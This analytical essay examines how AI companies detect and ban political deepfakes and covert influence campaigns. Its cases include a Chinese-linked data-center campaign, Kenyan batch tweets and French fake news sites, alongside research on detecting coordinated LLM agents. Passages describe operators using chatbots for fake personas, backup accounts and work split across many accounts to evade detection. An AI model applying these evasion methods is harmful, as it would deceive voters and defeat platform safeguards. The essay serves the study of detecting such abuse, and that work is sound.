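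In Deck's figures, Republican-affiliated groups account for 90% of the ads. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that Republicans view AI more favorably, so their campaigns risk less by using it. Democrats also make such videos. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted one of Trump and his officials crying in handcuffs. But an AI company that strictly enforced a rule against political deepfakes in 2026 would have refused far more Republican requests than Democratic ones, even if it applied the rule the same way to both parties. Companies already accused of bias against conservatives might hesitate to enforce the rule that strictly.

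### Satire, reenactment and deception

A company that wanted to ban only the deceptive videos would have to tell them apart from reenactments and jokes, and two more examples show why this is hard. Santa Clara University's *AI Fuels a New Wave of Political Lies* describes a rival campaign's video in which a fake Senator Jon Ossoff says he has only seen a farm on Instagram, which the real Ossoff never said. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined an ad by the conservative group Citizens for Sanity in which Talarico wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things".

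| Video | What was real | What was invented |
|---|---|---|
| Schumer on the shutdown | The quote | The performance |
| Talarico reading tweets | The tweets | The reading and the admiring remarks |
| Ossoff on farms | None of the words about farms | The words and the performance |
| Talarico singing | A remark that he loved the trans children who visited the Capitol | The song, the dress and part of his position |

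A classifier could have trouble distinguishing the Schumer and Ossoff videos. Both show a senator saying something damaging, but only Schumer's line appeared in a news article. A model with web search could probably find that article. It would have more trouble establishing that Ossoff had never said something similar at an unrecorded event.

The song poses a different problem, because an obviously fake video can still mislead. Most viewers would realize Talarico had not performed it, but they might come away with a false belief about his views. The lyrics have him celebrating "changing the gender of all your offspring", when he had said in an interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. A cartoonist could make the same exaggeration, and most people would not want an AI company to stop her.

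Campaigns also have an incentive to call any AI ad satire. An earlier ad from Paxton showed his primary opponent, John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman, and small text at the end described some of the footage as satire. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican candidate's AI ad for lacking the required labels, and he also called it satire.

An AI company has even less context than a platform, because it sees the request before anyone has published the result. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a video from Diaper Diplomacy, a political parody channel on YouTube, that shows politicians as children. Viewers who find the video there expect parody, but the company that generated the images can't know whether the customer will post them on a comedy channel or use them in an attack ad. Companies that produce only text have less context still. Anthropic's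 models do not generate images, video or audio, so Claude could contribute only a script to such an ad, and the script would look like ordinary dialogue.

### Labels, watermarks and cartoons

Refusing every realistic video of a politician would stop a lot of legitimate satire, so companies and lawmakers have mostly tried milder remedies, most commonly labels. The Schumer video had the words "AI GENERATED" in small, transparent text in a corner, and YouTube added its own notice. The Talarico tweets video had similar text, mostly fainter. Farid, who examines fakes professionally, said he did not notice it when he first watched, so someone scrolling past on a phone is unlikely to notice it either.

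Larger text would help, but the message would still be too vague. "AI GENERATED" is accurate for both the Schumer and Ossoff videos, but viewers can't learn from it that one quote is real and the other is not. A label such as "Schumer gave this quote to a news site; no recording exists" would be much more useful, but it would require someone to check the facts, which a generic label does not.

Generic labels can also make people distrust accurate material. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes an experiment by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), which made two versions of a mock ad for a mayoral race, one with AI content and one without. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, the researchers put disclaimers on both real and fake videos, and voters were significantly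 more distrustful of a video when it had one. AAPC's *Disclosed But Not Understood* adds that voters sometimes did not see the disclaimer at all. The consultants have an interest in lighter rules, but the finding about distrust is plausible. That distrust also gives a campaign that uses AI harmlessly, such as for a shot of a handshake, a reason not to disclose it.

Deepfakes would still do some harm even if everyone read and understood the labels on them. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave people with negative feelings even when they know the footage is synthetic. Nate Persily of Stanford was more worried about politicians dismissing genuine recordings as deepfakes. Labeling fake videos does not help show that a video a politician denies is real, except perhaps where people have come to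 expect every fake to be labeled.

Watermarks address part of Persily's concern. OpenAI adds two kinds of marker to the images its products generate. SynthID, which Google developed, is an invisible pattern in the image that can survive a screenshot. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches signed information about where the file came from. This information holds more detail than SynthID but is easier to lose. OpenAI has also released a public tool that checks an image for both.

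Watermarks can work well. In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas posted an image of what looked like a female version of Talarico, and Gemini identified within moments that most or all of it had been edited or generated with Google's AI. But somebody had to think of checking, and the result doesn't show whether a picture is a joke or a lie. The absence of a watermark also proves little, because a determined person can remove it or use a model that never adds one. Watermarks are therefore better at exposing careless fakes than at confirming that a recording is genuine.

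In October 2026, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT now produces a cartoon instead of a photorealistic image when a user asks for a picture that depicts election interference or might discourage people from voting. For example, a request for an image of officials dumping ballots in a river might produce a drawing that viewers would be unlikely to mistake for evidence. OpenAI says this allows illustration and social commentary, and that its bans on election interference still apply to cartoons.

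Producing a cartoon instead of refusing a request makes mistakes less serious. If OpenAI misjudges a teacher who wants a picture for a lesson on election fraud, she still gets one she can use. The cartoon style also stays with the image when someone crops or reposts it, unlike a caption. It does not prevent false text, though, since a cartoon can display the wrong election date as clearly as a photograph can. OpenAI gave no figures on how often the system turns harmless requests into cartoons or lets realistic images through.

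As OpenAI describes it, the practice covers images about interference and voting, so it would not have changed the Schumer or Talarico videos. A company could extend it to videos of real candidates who have not agreed to appear. The Republican committee could then have shown a cartoon Schumer speaking his actual words, which would have kept the criticism without falsely implying that a recording existed. The cartoon could still have had the same gleeful grin, but voters have long experience of discounting how cartoonists draw faces. A campaign that insisted on realism would have to use another company's model or an open-weight one, which is not much of an obstacle for a group that can spend millions on advertising.

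## Accurate claims from hidden accounts: the data center campaign of 2026

On June 10, 2026, OpenAI exposed a campaign that posted broadly accurate claims about electricity prices while posing as Americans who did not exist. OpenAI called the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon" and banned the ChatGPT accounts that had produced its material. The Republican committee did roughly the reverse when it released a fabricated performance by Chuck Schumer under its own name.

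### What the operators asked for

The campaign's operators wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked mainly for short English comments and comic strips. One subject was the capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power plants to be available in a future year. Households eventually cover the cost in their bills. The campaign's operators used a regional newspaper's reporting on auction prices and told ChatGPT to blame rising prices on demand from data centers and AI, and to stress that ordinary families would pay. They also had it add text making this point to generic pictures of the electricity market.

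Accounts on X posted the results with hashtags such as #capacityauction and links to real news stories. According to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*, several links led to local coverage of an auction held by PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. The price had hit the maximum allowed, $333.44 per megawatt-day, and PJM had still fallen short of its reliability target. These links took readers from fake accounts to accurate information about their electricity bills.

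The same operators asked ChatGPT for comments insulting Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li", and it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. OpenAI mentions no refusal of the electricity comments. Unlike an insult aimed at a named dissident, a comment about power bills contains nothing that seems likely to prompt one.

In another effort, the operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They used ChatGPT to write messages encouraging a former Chinese police officer who now lives in the country to talk about the failures of American policy.

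Some requests were closer to office work. The operators asked for code to automate logins on several platforms, and for help cleaning up lists of usernames and polishing reports on their own progress. One of these reports, about Facebook, recommended building believable personas with posts about daily life, having the accounts interact so that their support looked spontaneous, and keeping backup accounts in case Facebook removed some.

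OpenAI described a companion group, "Tech and Tariffs", whose users it could not tie to a particular institution. They had ChatGPT draw cartoons attacking President Trump's trade policy and told it to leave out China and its leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a site with comments. The group also generated batches of Chinese-language comments, some built on antisemitic tropes, so ChatGPT's refusals were less consistent than the Li Ying case suggests. When asked to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media, ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. Related X accounts falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised, though ChatGPT had apparently not written those posts. OpenAI put this activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale because it stayed on one platform and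 most posts got little or no response.

### What OpenAI showed and what it inferred

OpenAI's findings about the data center campaign are not equally well supported.

| Finding | Evidence OpenAI gave | OpenAI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT produced the comments and comics | Screenshots of the posts on X | Stated as fact |
| The operators posed as Americans | Description of their requests | Stated as fact |
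| The X accounts were fake | Screenshots, but no list of accounts | "Likely" |
| The operators were in China | Prompts in Chinese, use of VPNs | "Likely" |
| They worked for a private company with provincial government clients | Description of work reports, but no names | "Likely" |

The work reports are the best evidence of deceit because they describe plans for backup accounts, which a resident complaining about her bill would not make. But OpenAI did not publish the reports, name the company or the province, say how many accounts it had banned, or explain how it had connected the users to government clients. Some of this secrecy may protect its methods, but outsiders cannot verify the link to the Chinese state. The Chinese embassy told Reuters that it was not familiar with the research and opposed "groundless attacks", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese propagandists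 stoking dissent over Trump tariffs and data centres, OpenAI says*.

Outsiders can check more of what happened on X. On August 27, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and energy policy. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* noted that X's samples included the same illustrations as OpenAI's report. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, searched an archive of suspended X accounts for #capacityauction. TNW reported that he found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement, each of which had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill said that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers."

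Linvill's search would have missed posts without the hashtag, and he could not see other platforms. Still, his results independently support OpenAI's finding that the campaign had little reach. They also suggest that X had stopped much of this activity in January, months before either company told the public.

### Applying the three rules

Almost nothing in the electricity posts would violate a content rule against false claims. OpenAI called the debate legitimate, and X did not call any of the claims false. Blaming data centers for a family's bill simplifies the issue, since many things affect the price of power, but plenty of sincere people do the same.

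Others were quicker to find fault with the content. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), from a Washington think tank, described warnings about blackouts as "fearmongering", although PJM had missed its reliability target. OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, called the posts "misinformation". Neither label came from X or OpenAI. People who learn that a source is hostile easily assume that its claims are false.

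One comic may be an exception. *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), by Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, describes a ChatGPT comic strip made to look as if a Maryland news outlet had published it. OpenAI says only that the comics drew on a regional paper's reporting. If Alethea is right, a content rule against forged news could have caught that comic even if its claims about prices were all true.

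A behavior rule covers much more of the campaign. The operators invented American personas, wrote comments for them and planned to evade the platforms' checks. OpenAI bans fake comments and other astroturfing, and its investigators could apply that ban without deciding whether data centers raise bills or who was paying for the work.

A rule based on actors gives two grounds for banning the accounts. The operators were in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, so they broke its rules by connecting through VPNs, whatever they typed. They were also probably working for government clients. Their location is easier to establish than their client, but blocking a whole country also shuts out people with no connection to its government. Americans have a right to receive foreign propaganda, as Corliss Lamont did, but unlike the people who saw these accounts' posts, he knew where his magazine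 came from.

OpenAI says it banned the accounts after they had used its models for apparent covert influence operations. That is a finding about behavior, although the company does not cite a specific rule. The country block would have been enough to justify the ban, and the behavior alone probably would have been too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) includes a case of comment spamming that apparently came from the Philippines, where ChatGPT is available. The link to China probably mattered more to how OpenAI presented the case than to the ban, since the company put "PRC-linked" in the title of its report.

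### The same prompts from a resident

Suppose a woman in Maryland gives ChatGPT the same newspaper article and asks for the same comic to post under her own name. OpenAI's written policy would not prohibit this, because she is not inventing a persona and a complaint about electricity prices does not count as campaigning. ChatGPT would very likely draw the comic, since it drew one for the operators.

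The operators' posts about electricity prices did not break the campaign rule, but a large batch of posts urging a no vote would break it if the county put a data center on the ballot.

A resident who had moved from China might also write in Chinese and use a VPN, and OpenAI would wrongly stop her if it relied on those signals alone.

OpenAI has not said how often this happens. It could test its classifiers by sending the operators' electricity prompts from ordinary accounts, some in English and some in Chinese, and then publish how many they flagged.

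### The argument over who opposed data centers

Some officials and investors were already blaming China for local opposition when OpenAI published its report. WNYC's NPR story *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that in May, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum attributed some of the opposition to "foreign-sourced dark money". On the podcast *All-In*, fund manager Gavin Baker said it was starting to seem that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign.

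Industry groups made similar claims in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*, which appeared shortly before OpenAI's report. They admitted they could not say how many posts came from China or its proxies. The examples Axios quoted came from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, and some were based on real news. One repeated a story about people in Georgia who had lost water pressure near a Meta data center. Whoever runs a foreign account that repeats such a story may be working for a government or just trying to attract viewers.

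Critics answered that the opposition was home-grown. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Northern Virginia, told Axios she knew this because people all over the country asked her for help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA said that corporations that want to avoid criticism always point to "outside agitators".

The polls mostly support the critics. WNYC cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities. *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (Andy Lee Roth, 2026) notes that the opponents included majorities of both Democrats and Republicans. But Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* mentions a Harvard/MIT poll in which only 32% were opposed and 40% were in favor.

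Opinion also moved quickly, which is partly why some people suspected outside help. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) cites polls by the news site Heatmap in which registered voters went from an even split in August 2025 to 71% opposed in May 2026. But posts that nobody saw can't explain a change that large, and Masley thought American media coverage and ordinary land disputes were much better explanations.

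Foreign governments did try other channels. Alethea counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of 2026, or about four a day across the three countries. Alethea still called the American opposition to data centers authentic.

OpenAI did not blame China for the opposition either. "The debate existed already," said Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and now leads the company's threat investigations. He said OpenAI had seen no sign that the operation succeeded.

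Some readers drew a bigger conclusion anyway. In *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, Rosen (2026) called the report a "blockbuster" and China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the debate. FDD used the report to argue for sanctions on the contractors and on the Chinese officials who hire them. After X's announcement in August, Axios ran the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), though the article said that only about 200 accounts were involved and that the organic opposition was "very real". In September, two House Republicans alleged that China was exploiting tax-exempt groups to campaign against data centers, according to Nomani and Mizell (2026) in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*.

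DiResta objects in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that evidence of an influence effort doesn't show that it had any impact. OpenAI had good evidence that somebody tried to influence Americans, but none that they succeeded. The attempt was reason enough to ban the accounts, but not to doubt what residents said at a council meeting.

### A company that builds data centers

OpenAI has a large stake in this debate. It and the chipmaker Nvidia are backing a $500 billion data center in Ohio, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. A Michigan farm town had voted down plans for another data center, which OpenAI was pursuing with Oracle, according to a headline in Goldman's *Big tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year* (2026). OpenAI was therefore policing speech that could damage its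 business if enough people believed it.

OpenAI also took a side in the report, describing AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership". Many residents who oppose a local project would dispute that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. TNW's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient" for a company pushing to build. X has a similar conflict of interest, since its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centers.

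OpenAI can reply that it published its evidence and kept its claims about impact modest. It acknowledged that the operators had used legitimate news, and it reported no meaningful spread beyond their own accounts, an assessment that Linvill's search later supported. Although OpenAI gave the data center campaign no Breakout Scale category of its own, a company trying to frighten the public would probably not have stressed that the posts failed. DiResta, who thinks both companies have "skin in the game", credits OpenAI with disclosing much more than X, which gave no engagement figures and did not say what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

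This is a good reply to the charge of exaggeration, but it does less to answer the suspicion that OpenAI might look harder for its opponents than for its supporters. Suppose an agency used ChatGPT to invent forty neighbors who welcomed a new data center. The rule against astroturfing would apply just as strictly, but OpenAI would have less reason to search for the agency and even less to publicize it. Such a campaign is plausible, since groups on the industry's side also pay for messages. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) mentions a WIRED report that a group backed by tech figures had paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat. OpenAI would provide strong evidence of even-handedness if it caught a covert campaign in favor of data centers and published its findings in the same detail.

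Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told Business Insider that every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centers came from a big tech company with a "vested interest". Other sources include the research firm Graphika, which linked 119 fake accounts on 10 platforms to Spamouflage, the Chinese network that Facebook had been slow to report, according to Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026). Alethea does not build data centers either, but its report advises organizations with contested projects, which are natural customers for its monitoring, to assume that the local debate is a target.

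Sharing data with academics would help more. Between 2019 and 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. In October 2022, for example, Twitter gave researchers data on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the midterms. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, and 84% of these got no likes. Political pressure later helped shut the Observatory down.

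OpenAI could let researchers examine the banned accounts' prompts and work reports under similar terms. Private chats need more protection than public tweets, particularly if an account turns out to belong to an innocent person, but researchers could study the material without publishing it. They could check the two findings that outsiders now have to accept on trust: that the operators worked for provincial governments, and that all the banned accounts were part of the operation.

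### Sincere speakers who say the same thing

Kevin O'Leary, an investor from the television show *Shark Tank*, was planning Stratos, an enormous data center in Utah. On May 11, 2026, he said on Fox that his team had found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese Communist Party against the project. He named the Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a political consultancy, along with several people connected to them.

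Both groups denied it. WNYC reported that the Alliance's tax documents showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in other years of the past decade, which is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's talk of millions from China. Elevate had posted about the data center but was not central to the opposition. On June 25 O'Leary said he had "no evidence" that China was funding either group or the people he had named. Fox apologized the next day.

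The groups and two of their founders sued O'Leary and Fox for defamation in July. They say that Elevate lost clients and that the accusations affected the Alliance's fundraising (KSL, *Data center opponents sue Kevin O'Leary, Fox News*). They also allege threats to their safety (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled by*). O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab" and said the groups had used the remarks to raise money. Fox said it had corrected the record and would fight the case. Todd Weiler, a state senator who had shared the allegations, apologized after the retraction and wrote that he had been "duped."

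OpenAI did not cause this harm, because O'Leary made his accusation a month before the company's report and OpenAI accused no American group. The case shows that the label can harm people even when the accuser later withdraws it.

A correct attribution can also hurt sincere speakers. Covert operators often choose a complaint that is already popular, so when a company exposes them, an opponent can dismiss the many real people who share the complaint as repeating Chinese propaganda. DiResta compares this to the way some people on the left dismissed opponents as "Russian bots" after 2016. Hamilton 68 encouraged that habit by tracking the wrong accounts, but in the data center case, the dismissal would be unfair even if all the exposed accounts were Chinese.

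The Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* urges state policymakers to distinguish organic debate from narratives that "originate in or are fueled by Beijing". Checking where a narrative originated might work for a fabricated story, but it can't work for a complaint about electricity prices that Chinese operators copied from an American newspaper. Checking whether Beijing has fueled a narrative would count against any resident whose argument a fake account had repeated, so an official who sorts arguments this way will end up ignoring constituents.

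Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, handled the question better. After he froze data center construction that August, Fox News asked him whether China was driving people's concerns. He said China was trying to influence the debate but that he had acted after listening to Texans, who were worried about the projects near them.

If OpenAI had banned the accounts without naming China, opponents of the protests would have had less to quote, but Americans would not have learned that a foreign government's contractor was probably impersonating them. A better option is to name the country and give the scale in the same sentence, such as "about 90 posts, with no engagement". OpenAI could also state which of the operators' claims were accurate. It called the debate legitimate but never said whether the posts were right that data centers were raising people's bills.

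## Mass-produced political posts in Kenya and the detection of behavior

The data center campaign attracted attention largely because its operators were Chinese. A smaller operation in Kenya, also about electricity bills, had no known foreign backer. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, one user had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people.

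Many of the tweets praised Opiyo Wandayi, Kenya's energy minister, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was breaking apart ahead of the 2027 general election. The user supplied the topics, talking points, hashtags and often draft tweets, so Claude mostly added volume and a natural tone. The user also ran the same workflow for Kenyan retail brands. One job turned a promotional announcement into what looked like ordinary people's tweets, with a link in every fifth one.

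A content rule would have given Anthropic little basis for banning the account, because Kenyans are free to praise a minister and Anthropic does not say that the tweets about electricity were false. An actor rule would have given no stronger basis, because Anthropic never learned who the user was. It thought the user was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence of government involvement. It could still ban the account for what the user had asked Claude to do.

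Anthropic does not say how many of the accounts that posted the tweets were fake. It notes that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message. Influencers are real people with real accounts, so Facebook's original rule, which applied only when accounts were fake, would not have covered them. Anthropic's current policy covers both cases because it prohibits hiding a sponsor as well as inventing supporters.

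The way Anthropic found the operation is less reassuring. It began investigating only after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service. The user had stated the deception in the prompt, which should have made the request easier for Claude to recognize than many of the simulated operations in Anthropic's tests, but Anthropic mentions no refusals.

Anthropic put the operation in Category One of the Breakout Scale and said the tweets had failed to reach any real people. That is hard to know, since someone can read a tweet without responding to it, but the harm was probably small.

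### Larger operations in France and Bangladesh

LKM, the French advertising agency that ran about 70 invented news sites through one Claude account, worked on a much larger scale. It produced 8,913 articles, about 127 per site, under the names of nonexistent reporters. Each site had a matching account on X, and at least 250 other accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the articles.

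In every prompt, LKM asked for the same data format, exact character limits and three or four links to other pages on the site. Claude slanted the same story in opposite directions and added political angles to stories that had none. Anthropic concluded that the network wrote for whoever was paying.

Some of the evidence was public. On September 11, 2025, the sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. LKM had registered the sites' addresses within a ten-week period and hosted them together, which helped investigators trace the sites to the Claude account.

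Anthropic named the agency but could not confirm who its customers were. It suspected that at least one had an interest in the Congo conflict, partly because the sites had published 318 articles about the country, most of them favorable to its government. Those articles were less than 4% of the total, so they are weak evidence on their own. Most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in its first weeks had ties to Congo, which is better evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed the work, so a rule against foreign states would not have covered it.

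Anthropic banned the organization as well as the account. LKM also did ordinary advertising work, and if its staff used Claude for that, the ban presumably ended that use too. Banning the whole organization seems fair when the agency itself ran the deception, but it would be harsh if one employee had done so in secret.

The argument for content rules is stronger in a case from Bangladesh, where a single operator used Claude to invent news stories in Bengali that favored the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The operator called the output "fake news" and wrote that nobody knew it was fake. The stories accused the party's opponents of being foreign agents, among other things, and were meant for video livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof that the party was involved.

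The operator's software requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, and the operator spread the work over 29 Claude accounts. If the operator divided the work evenly, each account made three or four batches, which could look like light use by an amateur journalist.

A rule against false news would cover all of this, even if investigators never connected the accounts. But a classifier given one of the stories would need a good deal of information about Bangladeshi politics to identify it as invented. Anthropic had the operator's admission, but few operators are likely to provide one.

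### Signals and the honest uses that share them

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models that each screen for a particular kind of violation. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and user reports. Companies have good reason not to publish exactly what these systems check for, but the cases show some useful signals, all of which honest users also produce.

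| Signal | Where it appeared | Honest use that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed batch size | Fifty tweets at a time in Kenya | A shop preparing two months of posts |
| Fixed output format | LKM's articles | A publisher whose software puts text straight onto a web page |
| One story slanted in opposite directions | LKM's rewrites | A debate coach, or a researcher testing a model for bias |
| Instruction to hide the origin | "Spontaneous" tweets in Kenya | A person writing in a second language who wants to sound natural |
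| Linked accounts | The 29 accounts in Bangladesh | Students who share a university network |
| Tip from another company | OpenAI's warning about Kenya | A user whom the other company banned by mistake |

Batch sizes and formats are weak evidence because much ordinary business software uses similar ones. The instruction to hide the posts' origin is much stronger evidence, depending on its wording. Copywriters routinely ask for text that sounds authentic, but a request to make fifty posts look as if they came from unconnected people describes a deception. An operator can easily leave that instruction out, but would find it harder to do without a large number of posts.

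An operator can also give an honest-sounding reason for the work. Anthropic describes a platform, linked to a technology company in Istanbul, that posed as a tool for countering disinformation while running about a thousand fake accounts aimed mainly at Malaysia. People who actually counter disinformation also build dashboards that track fake accounts, and they might ask Claude for similar code.

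Coordination alone is not a sign of deceit either. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives online fandoms as an example of harmless coordination and harassment by trolls as an example of the harmful kind. A fan club organizer who asks a chatbot for fifty posts for members to share would trigger the batch-size signal.

Tips are valuable because, as OpenAI has observed, such activity is rarely limited to one platform. The Kenyan case also shows that banning an operator at one company may just move the work to another. But sharing tips can also spread mistakes. If OpenAI wrongly banned a marketer and passed on her details, Anthropic might treat OpenAI's suspicion as evidence.

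### How many honest users a good test flags

Even an accurate test can flag far more honest users than covert operators, because operators are rare. Suppose an AI company has 100 million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to operators. Its screening test flags 90% of the operators and only 0.1% of everyone else. The test correctly flags 900 accounts and wrongly flags about 100,000. If the company banned every flagged account, more than 99% of the bans would be mistakes.

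Even a test that flagged all 1,000 operators would flag about 100,000 honest users if its false positive rate stayed the same.

The company could add a confirming test that flags half of the operators and 0.1% of honest users. If the two tests are independent, the results depend on how the company combines them.

| Rule for flagging an account | Operators caught | Operators missed | Honest users flagged |
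|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test alone | 900 | 100 | About 100,000 |
| Both tests must agree | 450 | 550 | About 100 |
| Either test is enough | 950 | 50 | About 200,000 |

Requiring both tests to flag an account loses half of the operators the company had found, but it spares about 99,900 honest users. About 82% of the remaining flags are correct. It also makes human review practical. At half an hour per account, one investigator working full time could review the 550 accounts flagged by both tests in about seven weeks, while the screening test's list would take about 25 years.

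Missing 450 operators is probably acceptable if the company bans the users it flags, since most of these operations reach few people and a wrongly banned user may lose work she depends on. If a flag leads only to a warning or a slower connection, the company can accept more mistaken flags.

The calculation relies heavily on the two tests being independent, meaning that an honest user who fails the screening test is no more likely than any other honest user to fail the confirming test. Suppose the screening test looks for large batches and the confirming test looks for fixed formats. A social media manager for a supermarket chain might routinely produce both. If 10% of the honest users on the screening list also failed the confirming test, about 10,000 of them would be flagged along with the 450 operators, and only about 4% of the flags would be correct.

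A confirming test should therefore use evidence with a different cause, such as the discovery that fake accounts have posted the text. A good tip also helps, because it gives investigators a group in which operators are common. If OpenAI passed on 20 accounts and half belonged to operators, the screening test should flag about nine of the ten operators and almost certainly none of the honest users. But this works only if OpenAI suspected those users for reasons other than their large batches, because testing for large batches a second time would add very little.

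### Combining signals in practice

Research on social media suggests that real signals are far from independent. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) studied seven kinds of shared activity, such as using the same hashtag or reposting the same message, across 26 known influence operations. For each pair of accounts, they estimated how likely two independent users would be to act so close together in time.

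Combining data on seven activities helped less than it could have in theory. Seven equally strong and independent signals should reveal a group even if each is only about 38% as strong as a single signal would need to be. But the researchers could compare an average pair of accounts on only 1.34 of the seven activities, and different members of an operation took part in different ones. The combined data made an operation easy to detect only if at least one activity had already made it easy by itself.

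Their methods also found an unusually tight cluster of accounts in almost every dataset, whether or not it was the operation. When they combined all seven activities, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the cluster belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined coincidence. Most of the others were ordinary accounts included for comparison. So an investigator who finds a tight cluster still has to show that its members are working together and are not just busy people reacting to the same news.

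The results depended heavily on how the researchers defined coincidence. When they accounted for little beyond the period in which people were active, 84% of the data sets fell into the range where detection should be easy. When they also accounted for many people sharing a popular item at once, only 36% did. A company that reports "statistically unlikely" coordination should therefore say what it compared the accounts with.

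### Whether AI agents can avoid looking coordinated

Software agents that each run an account might be harder to detect than one person making batches of tweets. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people identified AI-written text with only 50% to 52% accuracy, and warns that coordinated influence may be visible only across many messages. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, similarly suggest that looking at accounts one at a time may miss coordination. They simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents but did not test whether a detector could find them.

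Agents with a common goal tend to be detectable because their posts are alike. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with 40 ordinary agents and ten campaign agents that had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the campaign agents' posts had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.62 for the ordinary agents. Their posts were this similar even when the campaign agents did not know who their teammates were.

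When the researchers told the campaign agents who was on their team, the share of the agents' reposts that went to teammates rose from 82% to 96%. Letting them discuss and vote on a strategy added little. But the agents' task was to spread a hashtag, which rewards repetition, and they were not asked to stay hidden. Ten sincere supporters who gave a chatbot the same talking points might also sound alike.

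Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, came closer to testing concealment. They collected more than a million messages about the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service. They then added fictional AI-written campaigns to the data, so they knew which channels a detector should find. Each campaign had five to 20 channels, which mixed its messages with ordinary posts.

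Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each failed when a campaign avoided that signal. A detector that compared the meaning of posts separated the busier campaigns from real channels almost perfectly, even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. It mostly missed quieter campaigns, where an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign.

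A more sensitive detector could catch more of a quiet campaign, but it would also flag more real channels. When the detector was set to find 80% of the channels in one such campaign, it also flagged about 17% of the real channels. That is more than 160 times the error rate in the hypothetical calculation, though the comparison is only rough because Telegram channels differ from chatbot accounts.

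These flags covered 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared wording, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Israel and Iran. A neutrally worded behavior rule can therefore burden one political group more than others. Some of the flags may have been correct, because nobody knows whether all the real channels were independent of one another.

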